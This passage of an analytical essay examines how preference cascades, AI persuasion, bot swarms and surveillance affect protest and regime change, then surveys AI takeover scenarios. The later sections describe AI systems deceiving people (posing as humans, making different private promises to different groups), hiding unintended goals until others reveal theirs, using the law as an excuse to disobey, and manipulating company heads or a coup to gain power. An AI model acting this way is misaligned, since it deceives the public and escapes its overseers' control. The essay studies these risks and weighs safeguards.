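A false report of a large crowd can produce one, as the invented turnout figures in Leipzig may have done. In the bell-shaped example with a standard deviation of 12, the protest has stalled at about 4% of the population and the tipping point is 8.6%. Suppose everyone hears, falsely, that 10% of the country will march on Sunday. The 10.6% or so of people with thresholds of 10% or lower turn up, and the protest keeps growing without further false reports. If the rumoured figure had been 7%, only 6.7% would have come and the protest would have shrunk back to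 4%.

Fake accounts can make people expect a large protest, but they can't add to the actual crowd. If the crowd is much smaller than people expected, the movement looks weak and the next rumour is less believable. Expecting a bigger crowd can also lead people to stay home, as it did in Hong Kong.

Faked video could also mislead officers during a coup. An officer who saw a call like President Erdoğan's in 2016 might now wonder whether it was real. Similar doubts arose in Gabon after President Ali Bongo fell ill in 2018 and disappeared from view. Critics called his New Year video a deepfake, and a week later soldiers cited the address as a reason for trying to seize power. The coup failed, and later examinations found no proof that the video was faked.

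### Do people follow automated accounts?

Researchers have little direct evidence that automated accounts change what people think others believe. A 2019 simulation by Björn Ross and colleagues comes closest to the theory of cascades. The simulated people fell silent when they seemed to be in the minority, and bots making up just 2% to 4% of the network could often determine which side fell silent. The result depends on how readily the researchers assumed people would fall silent.

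Experiments with real people have had mixed results. According to the review in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to other people in simple visual tasks, but they conform more readily when they are unsure of the answer. Several AI personas that share someone's identity can encourage that person to donate. But one study suggests that people treat AI as a search tool and don't see agreement among several AIs as a sign that the AIs are right.

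In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), 127 students in China worked towards shared descriptions of abstract shapes in groups with different proportions of AI agents. The researchers conclude that the agents changed how the groups reached agreement. However, only six people took part in the groups with the most agents, and the task did not involve strong political feelings.

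In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave small public awards to most of a sample of 2,442 Reddit posts and comments. Some awards came from an account that looked human and others from one openly identified as a bot. Neither kind of award made recipients more active, and bot awards described as handed out by lottery made them slightly less active. We can learn little about swarms from this, because the bots were openly identified as bots and didn't express political opinions.

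A more relevant experiment caused a scandal in 2025, when it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had let AI accounts pose as people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their views. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments. According to a draft of the results, they were several times as persuasive as human users, and nobody had raised suspicions about them. The team dropped its plans to publish after the forum's moderators complained. If the draft was right, AI accounts can pass as people and win arguments, but the experiment did not show whether they can fake a majority.

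### Why so little has happened so far

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. In 2023, Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued that cheaper misinformation would make little difference, since there was already far more of it than people wanted to read.

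Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion on the American midterm elections of November 2026 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans paid for about 90% of them, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. If a conversation moved one in five of those who replied, about the same share as the open conversation about basic income did, the campaign would have gained about 340 votes per 100,000 people texted.

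Influence operations have done badly too. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, reached a significant real audience, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the Midas Project, an American watchdog, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) treats swarms in Mali and Ethiopia as a plausible next step, not as something already in use.

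The election results are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the money went on advertisements, which are less persuasive than conversations, and the Republicans may have lost for other reasons. We also know only about the influence operations that someone caught.

A better reply to the sceptics is that a swarm doesn't have to change anyone's opinion on the issue itself. The fake accounts writing about Nvidia could fail to convince a single reader about export controls and still give thousands the impression, after a few seconds of scrolling, that many Americans oppose them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts reshaping common knowledge as a form of persuasion, and considers AI's persuasive abilities much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. The experiments on conversations did not measure AI's ability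 to reshape common knowledge.

Buckley and colleagues' experiments in Russia showed that believing others have changed sides can influence people. But fake accounts have to reach people to create that belief. During Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign relied on human staff, who could not work at the speed and scale that AI allows. It is unknown whether more accounts would reach more people or just reach the same 1% more often.

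Fear of swarms could also make cascades less likely. If people assume that most political accounts are fake, they learn little about their neighbours from a real wave of online criticism, and a government can dismiss it as the work of bots. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, expects lost trust in institutions to do more harm than persuasion. Crowds that people can see in person would then matter more, as they did before social media.

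### Finding people who already agree

An AI assistant could also start a cascade without lying or changing anyone's mind. People ask assistants about things they would not discuss at work, so a company whose assistant has many millions of users might learn more about private preferences than any pollster. The company could then tell users how many others share their views, or put like-minded users in touch with one another.

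In the stalled protest at 4%, about 9.1% of the population have thresholds of 9% or lower. If they all came out on the same day, each would have enough company, and the crowd would be past the tipping point. Those not already protesting stay at home because the turnout is only 4%. An AI assistant that knew their thresholds could tell all of them about one another at the same time. This would work like a fundraising site that charges donors only if enough others pledge money.

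This is an argument, and no one is known to have tried it in practice, but some of what it would require already exists. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Anthropic used a method meant to protect users' privacy, and a similar method could presumably count how many users dislike their government. Telling husbands in Riyadh the results of an anonymous survey was enough to change what some of them did.

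AI can also help people find statements they agree on. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI collected the private opinions of people in small groups and wrote statements that each group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. But the participants were discussing ordinary political questions in Britain and had little reason to hide what they thought.

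In a dictatorship, the main obstacle would be trust. Users would have to believe that the other opponents were real and not a police trap, and that those people had received the same message and believed it too. The police would also want the list of the 9% most willing to protest. People who think the government can read their conversations will be as careful with an assistant as with an interviewer, so the company would learn mostly what they pretend to think. Whoever controls the assistant could also choose which opponents to connect, and so help one movement find its supporters but not another.

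### Watching people more closely

Governments have already used AI to suppress dissent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology for their police after unrest. The economists also tested whether the technology reduced protest. People protest more in good weather, but this effect was weaker in places that had already bought more of the technology.

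This is some of the best evidence that AI can prevent protest, because the study relies on changes in the weather, which local officials don't control. But the economists counted protests from news reports, so they may have missed protests that journalists didn't cover. Places that bought more cameras may also have strengthened their policing in other ways. Most of the protests were local, so the study can't show how well the cameras would work against a national uprising.

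Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) reports that as digital surveillance spread through Chinese counties, local governments arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep everybody fairly content. Once the police can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

In a threshold model, police who can identify the instigators need far fewer arrests to stop a protest. In the bell-shaped example with a standard deviation of 13, everyone would eventually join. But the protest stalls below 5% if the police arrest about 1.25% of the population beforehand, all of them instigators and fewer than half of the total number of instigators. If the police had to pick people at random, they would need to arrest far more.

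Censorship can work partly because people don't look for what it hides. In one experiment, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit foreign news sites for a time, many kept reading the sites afterwards and became more critical of the government.

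Language models could extend surveillance from faces to conversations, because they can read far more messages than human censors. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could harass critics until they withdraw from public life. Both would make speaking out riskier, but so far the evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from camera surveillance.

Surveillance doesn't make a government safe from revolt. Iran was using facial recognition to enforce women's dress rules well before the uprising of December 2025. Close monitoring can also leave a ruler badly informed, because people who know AI is scanning their messages will praise the government in private too.

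### When a divided public suits a ruler

If persuasion becomes cheap, those in power may also come to prefer a public that they can easily swing either way. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change how many people support them. The elite prefers such a public because it doesn't know which policy it will want next year.

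Suppose 70% of people support the policy the elite wants today, and the elite is equally likely to want the opposite policy next year. Let the cost of moving opinion grow with the square of the distance, so that moving it 20 points costs four times as much as moving it 10. If support is at p this year, the elite pays to move it there from 70%, and has a one-in-two chance of having to move it on to 50% next year. It therefore chooses p to minimise:

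(0.7 − p)² + ½(p − 0.5)²

The elite spends money to lower support for its own current policy from 70% to about 63%, because a smaller majority will be cheaper to reverse. If persuasion were expensive enough, the elite would leave opinion at 70%. Cheaper persuasion therefore pulls opinion towards an even split. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean this split, not hatred between the two halves.

Competition can reverse the incentive to keep the public evenly divided. If a rival may take power next year, a divided public is as easy for the rival to swing as for the current elite. Each side may then prefer a majority too large for the other to overturn. Whether easier persuasion divides people or unites them depends on which incentive is stronger.

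The model is not backed by data, and the experiment on basic income suggests that changing a whole population's opinions is still difficult. The model also ignores preference falsification, because it assumes people's support is whatever the elite has paid for. A ruler facing possible revolt might not want an evenly divided public, because half the population would then have a reason to join a protest.

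### What AI has been shown to do

AI has been shown to reduce unrest in one real political system, through facial recognition in China, which slows or prevents cascades. The petition experiments suggest that AI could instead encourage cascades, because chatbots got people to act on views they already held. But those people were safe, and the researchers had paid them to take part.

Chatbots can also move private opinions in whichever direction their operators choose, so they could help either a government or its opponents. The effect was large when people agreed to a conversation about politics and very small when the chatbot had to work its arguments into conversations about other subjects. Researchers have not yet shown that AI accounts can make people across a whole population misjudge what their neighbours think, or that an assistant can bring a government's hidden opponents together.

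## AI takeover scenarios that depend on public allegiance

Writers who expect AI to take power disagree about how much public support it would need. Some expect people to hand over influence gradually, without ever deciding to. Others expect a small group, or an AI itself, to seize power regardless of what the public thinks. An AI could also gain power through a preference cascade, in which open support for it, or for a government it controls, stays low for years and then spreads in weeks, but hardly anyone has argued that this will happen.

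### Losing influence little by little

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose control of society even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system plots against anyone. In their view, governments and companies serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without human labour. A government can't neglect all its workers, clerks and soldiers while it needs them to pay taxes, run its offices and defend it, but it can if AI does their work.

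A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry lets AI draft regulations because that is faster. Each change makes the next harder to resist. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying, and people who have lost their jobs may come to depend on state support when the state no longer needs their taxes. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI what laws to pass and what the existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

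In this account people don't have to transfer their loyalty to AI. Their loyalty just stops mattering, so a poll might find nothing wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent states that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. Oil money helped the Gulf monarchies survive the Arab Spring. The Shah of Iran had plenty of it too, but strikes in the oilfields helped bring him down because he still depended on oil workers, even though he didn't need his people's taxes. AI could be more dangerous than oil because it might also replace the workers such a state still needs.

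*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar future, in which a country's economic and military power no longer depends on its population. The rich and powerful would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe and compares it to a phase transition, like water freezing, because the whole political order would change.

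### Entrenched ideologies

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined persuasive chatbots, and "coaches" that would read your conversation with someone and tell you how to win them over. He expected the followers of an ideology to use such tools on outsiders and on themselves, making ideologies spread more easily and become harder to leave. He thought the tools would probably improve gradually, and so would people's defences. He gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

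Kokotajlo had predicted fewer and stronger ideologies, but after a reader's comment he later acknowledged that he might have put too much weight on their number and too little on how committed people are to them. He also withdrew part of his subtitle, which had described an "AI takeover without AGI or agency". He still thought the phrase would fit some cases, such as a group that used AI to make itself ever more devoted to a cause and then conquered everyone else. Humans would do all the planning and fighting, and the conquest would look like an ordinary war.

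In 2021 Kokotajlo also forecast a rise in AI-generated propaganda. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises his forecasts from that year but lists this one among the exceptions, and he has since agreed that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

If persuasion tools did entrench ideologies, sudden switches would become rarer. A cascade depends on people who change sides when others do, and there would be fewer of them. In the naming game with a five-round memory, the tipping point disappeared when a quarter of the group always used the old name.

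### Insiders and force

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a few people could use AI to seize a country. Plotters have always needed many helpers, who could refuse, but AI could do much of the helpers' work. A head of government might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might make AI systems that are secretly loyal to its chief executive, which the army later buys. Or a small group might have sole use of an AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, hacking and persuading people.

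Persuasion is only one skill on that list. The likely plotters already run a government, an army or an AI company, so they don't need to win over the public first. This fits Svolik's finding that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators he counted.

Davidson explains in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that a military coup is abrupt because resistance ends once everyone sees that nobody is opposing it. This is Singh's coordination game, so an ordinary coup involves a small cascade among officers. As AI does more of the officers' work, fewer officers' expectations matter.

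An AI acting for itself might also start by persuading insiders. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies would be easy targets, since people who expect AI to go well are more likely to end up in those jobs. One convinced chief executive could give an AI more computers and staff than a million sympathetic voters could. But the persuasion experiments measured average shifts in opinion across large groups, so they don't show that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing.

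An AI may not need to persuade leaders. According to a comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, they would be tempted to defer to it on every question of strategy because it was competent. A president who had ignored its advice three times and regretted it each time would need no further argument for following it.

It is also unclear who would rule after an AI-enabled coup. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter has made it much easier for the AI to take power instead.

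### The case for a sudden switch

*Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, comes fairly close to predicting a sudden switch. Political ideas usually spread from person to person. An AI could instead talk to millions of people directly, and Burtell and Woodside warn that this might change mass opinion quickly. But they are describing fast persuasion, which, unlike a preference cascade, doesn't require people to have been hiding their views.

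*Would we see it coming* applies Kuran's and Granovetter's theories to AI systems instead of citizens. It describes a hypothetical population of AI agents, some of which secretly have goals their makers didn't intend and reveal them only once enough other agents have revealed theirs. The essay acknowledges that no evidence supports its central premise, that AI agents respond to one another in this way.

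A preference cascade in favor of an AI might go as follows. Over several years, more and more people come to think an AI would govern better than politicians, but they keep quiet because their friends would find the idea shameful. Many officials and army officers secretly agree. Then an AI handles a flood or a banking crisis much better than the government does, and a few well-known people say openly that it should be in charge. Others admit they agree, and within a month ministers can no longer count on being obeyed.

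### What the switch would need

A cascade of this kind needs hidden support, and there is little sign that much exists. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some seats in parliament to algorithms. That figure is surprisingly high, but the respondents shared their view openly with a pollster. Where people can express such views without being punished, most of the support is probably already visible.

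People may hide how much they already rely on AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. A judge who secretly lets an AI write her rulings may believe that her colleagues write their own. If a few judges admitted using AI this way, many others might too, revealing that a court seemingly run by people had depended on AI for years. However, the judge may use AI only to save time, and could be horrified by the idea of an AI government.

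Supporters would also have to see one another, probably in person. Online support for an AI would be unusually hard to believe, because the AI could have written it.

The spread of thresholds is a further obstacle, since many people would probably refuse to support rule by AI whatever others did. In the bell-shaped example with a standard deviation of 13, everyone eventually joined. If one person in five never joins and the rest keep the same distribution of thresholds, turnout stalls at just under 5% of the population. Outright refusal by about 16% of people is enough to stop the cascade, because it reduces the number of early joiners, on whom everyone else depends.

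Finally, soldiers and police would have to stand aside or defect. They might do so for the same reasons as in Leipzig or Tunis, because a conscript who won't shoot his neighbours won't do so just because they are demanding an AI government. But officers would also have to guess how their colleagues felt about taking orders from a machine, and none of them would have seen an army defect to an AI.

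### Persuading people first

In Kuran's account of the Iranian Revolution, millions of Iranians already disliked the Shah, so Khomeini needed them to protest openly more than he needed to change their minds. An AI would start without such hidden supporters and would have to win people over first, which would be slow unless they agreed to talk about politics with it.

An AI could avoid some of the work of winning public support by joining an opposition that already exists. People who want their government gone don't have to like AI to march. Khomeini promised different things to different groups, and an AI that talks to each person privately could do this on a far larger scale. Two people could expose it by comparing their conversations, though Khomeini's supporters could also have compared what he promised them.

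### Who takes over afterwards

Even if a crowd removed the government, it might not put the AI in power. In Romania and Egypt, better-organised rivals soon pushed aside the protesters who had brought down the rulers. Whoever already has an organisation, weapons or a widely acceptable candidate has the best chance of taking over.

An AI could have some of these advantages. If protesters chose an interim leader online, as Nepal's did, an AI that summarised the discussion for thousands of people could influence their choice. More importantly, an AI that already ran the tax office, the payment system and the army's supplies would still be running them the day after the government fell, and the new ministers would have to work through it.

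The gradual and sudden accounts are therefore largely compatible. A cascade could determine when a government falls, and who benefits could depend on the influence that AI had gained over the previous ten years.

### When machines replace soldiers

People have stopped rulers at the last moment by refusing to cooperate, as in Leipzig and Tunis. Kulveit and colleagues see two separate restraints on rulers. Soldiers can disobey an order, and a government can't safely harm the part of the population its soldiers come from. Automated police and armies would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before any soldier had to decide whether to obey.

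Suppose a government survives as long as at least 30% of its forces obey it, and its machines always do. If a is the share of its forces that are machines, it falls only when the share of human soldiers who refuse is greater than:

0.7 / (1 − a)

| Share of forces that are machines | Share of human soldiers who must refuse |
|---|---|
| None | More than 70% |
| 10% | More than 78% |
| 20% | More than 88% |
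| 30% or more | Even all of them are not enough |

Suppose a government needs the obedience of 30% of its forces to stay in power. That figure is invented, but some such figure exists for any government, and once machines alone can supply it, no mutiny by human soldiers can bring the government down. In this example, that happens while 70% of the forces are still human. A fully human army that automated by two percentage points a year would reach that point in fifteen years, and could seem no different throughout.

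Soldiers might sooner lose their willingness to refuse orders to fire, because a soldier who expects machines to fire on the crowd anyway would risk prison without saving anyone.

But machines still need people to repair them, guard their data centres and keep the electricity on. Even if machines had replaced the soldiers, these technicians could strike, as the Shah's oil workers did. This would protect the public only until AI replaced the technicians too, and it would not help if they were replaced before the soldiers.

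Automated forces might also change sides all at once. Human soldiers differ in their courage and opinions, so a mutiny usually gives some warning. A thousand copies of one AI model may all react identically to the same event. *Would we see it coming* finds that identical simulated agents all switch in a single step, and that watching their behaviour gives no warning. That result follows from the assumptions of the simulation, but a hidden loyalty or a security flaw in one model would affect every copy in the same way.

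### Honest polls and safe dissent

Honest polls would make a sudden switch in allegiance easier to anticipate. Hungary's independent pollsters showed Orbán behind a year and a half before he lost. To detect support for rule by AI, pollsters would have to ask people what they would do as well as what they like. For example, they could ask whether people would follow an AI-run ministry's instructions if parliament objected.

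Pollsters also need to know that their respondents are people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks in online surveys. Anyone who wanted to fake public support for an AI could therefore start by faking poll responses, and pollsters may have to return to interviewing people in person.

Polls would be less useful against gradual disempowerment, because people can be content with a government they no longer influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, for instance by measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the share of popular films, books and articles that people make. None of these measures comes with a threshold below which human influence is too low.

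If people can disagree safely, they have less to hide, so opinion changes earlier and in smaller steps. That safety protects supporters of an AI government as well as its opponents. It makes a surprise less likely but can't prevent a takeover that most people openly want.

Safe ways to dissent may matter most inside the organisations that build and use AI. Ten engineers might each suspect that their company's model secretly favours the chief executive, and each keep quiet because the others do. One remedy is a service that holds each complaint until somebody else makes the same one. Callisto, an American service for survivors of sexual assault, does this for people who name the same attacker. A similar service for the engineers would lower the risk of going first, provided the chief executive didn't control it.

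### Proving that accounts are human

It would be harder for an AI to fake a crowd if readers knew which accounts were human. AI companies can put a hidden signature in their models' text, and the European Union's AI Act requires many AI systems to tell people that they are talking to a machine. *Artificial Influence* notes that an AI can still persuade people who know it is an AI. Labels therefore help prevent false impressions of what other people think, but do little to counter a good argument. They also do little about freely available models, since anyone running one can leave the label off.

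A stronger method is to have people prove they are human. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let you show a website that you are a real person without revealing which one. Each person could get only one from a given issuer, so an operator with 10,000 fake accounts would need 10,000 willing people. But some people would sell their credentials, and others would let an AI write everything they post.

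Proof-of-humanity credentials need to be anonymous. If a government could trace each credential to its owner, the police would be able to identify the government's critics, and fear would silence more people than the fake accounts had misled.

### A duty to refuse

German law forbids soldiers to obey an order that would be a crime. After reunification, German courts also convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to cross the Wall, although the guards had been following orders. Rules like these make individual soldiers afraid to obey criminal orders. They also give an officer who is thinking of refusing a reason to expect that others will refuse too, because every officer learned the same duty in training.

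The duty is weakest when the law is in doubt. Plotters usually claim to be defending the constitution, and a ruler who has replaced the judges can get them to declare almost any order lawful.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups too. They recommend that experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person control enough military AI to seize power. With several suppliers, one corrupted model couldn't give coup plotters control of the whole army.

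An AI that can refuse orders has to judge which ones are unlawful, and it might get this wrong during a real invasion. An AI with goals of its own could also use the law as an excuse to disobey. Its designers could reduce that risk by letting it decline and report an order, but not take any action of its own.

Another safeguard is to keep enough people in the armed forces that their refusal to obey orders would still matter. This doesn't depend on an AI judging correctly, so it would be the most reliable of these safeguards if countries kept to it, but it may also require them to give up the most. Human soldiers are slower than machines, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push human soldiers out. A government would be asking its generals to accept a weaker army in order to preserve soldiers' ability to refuse its orders.
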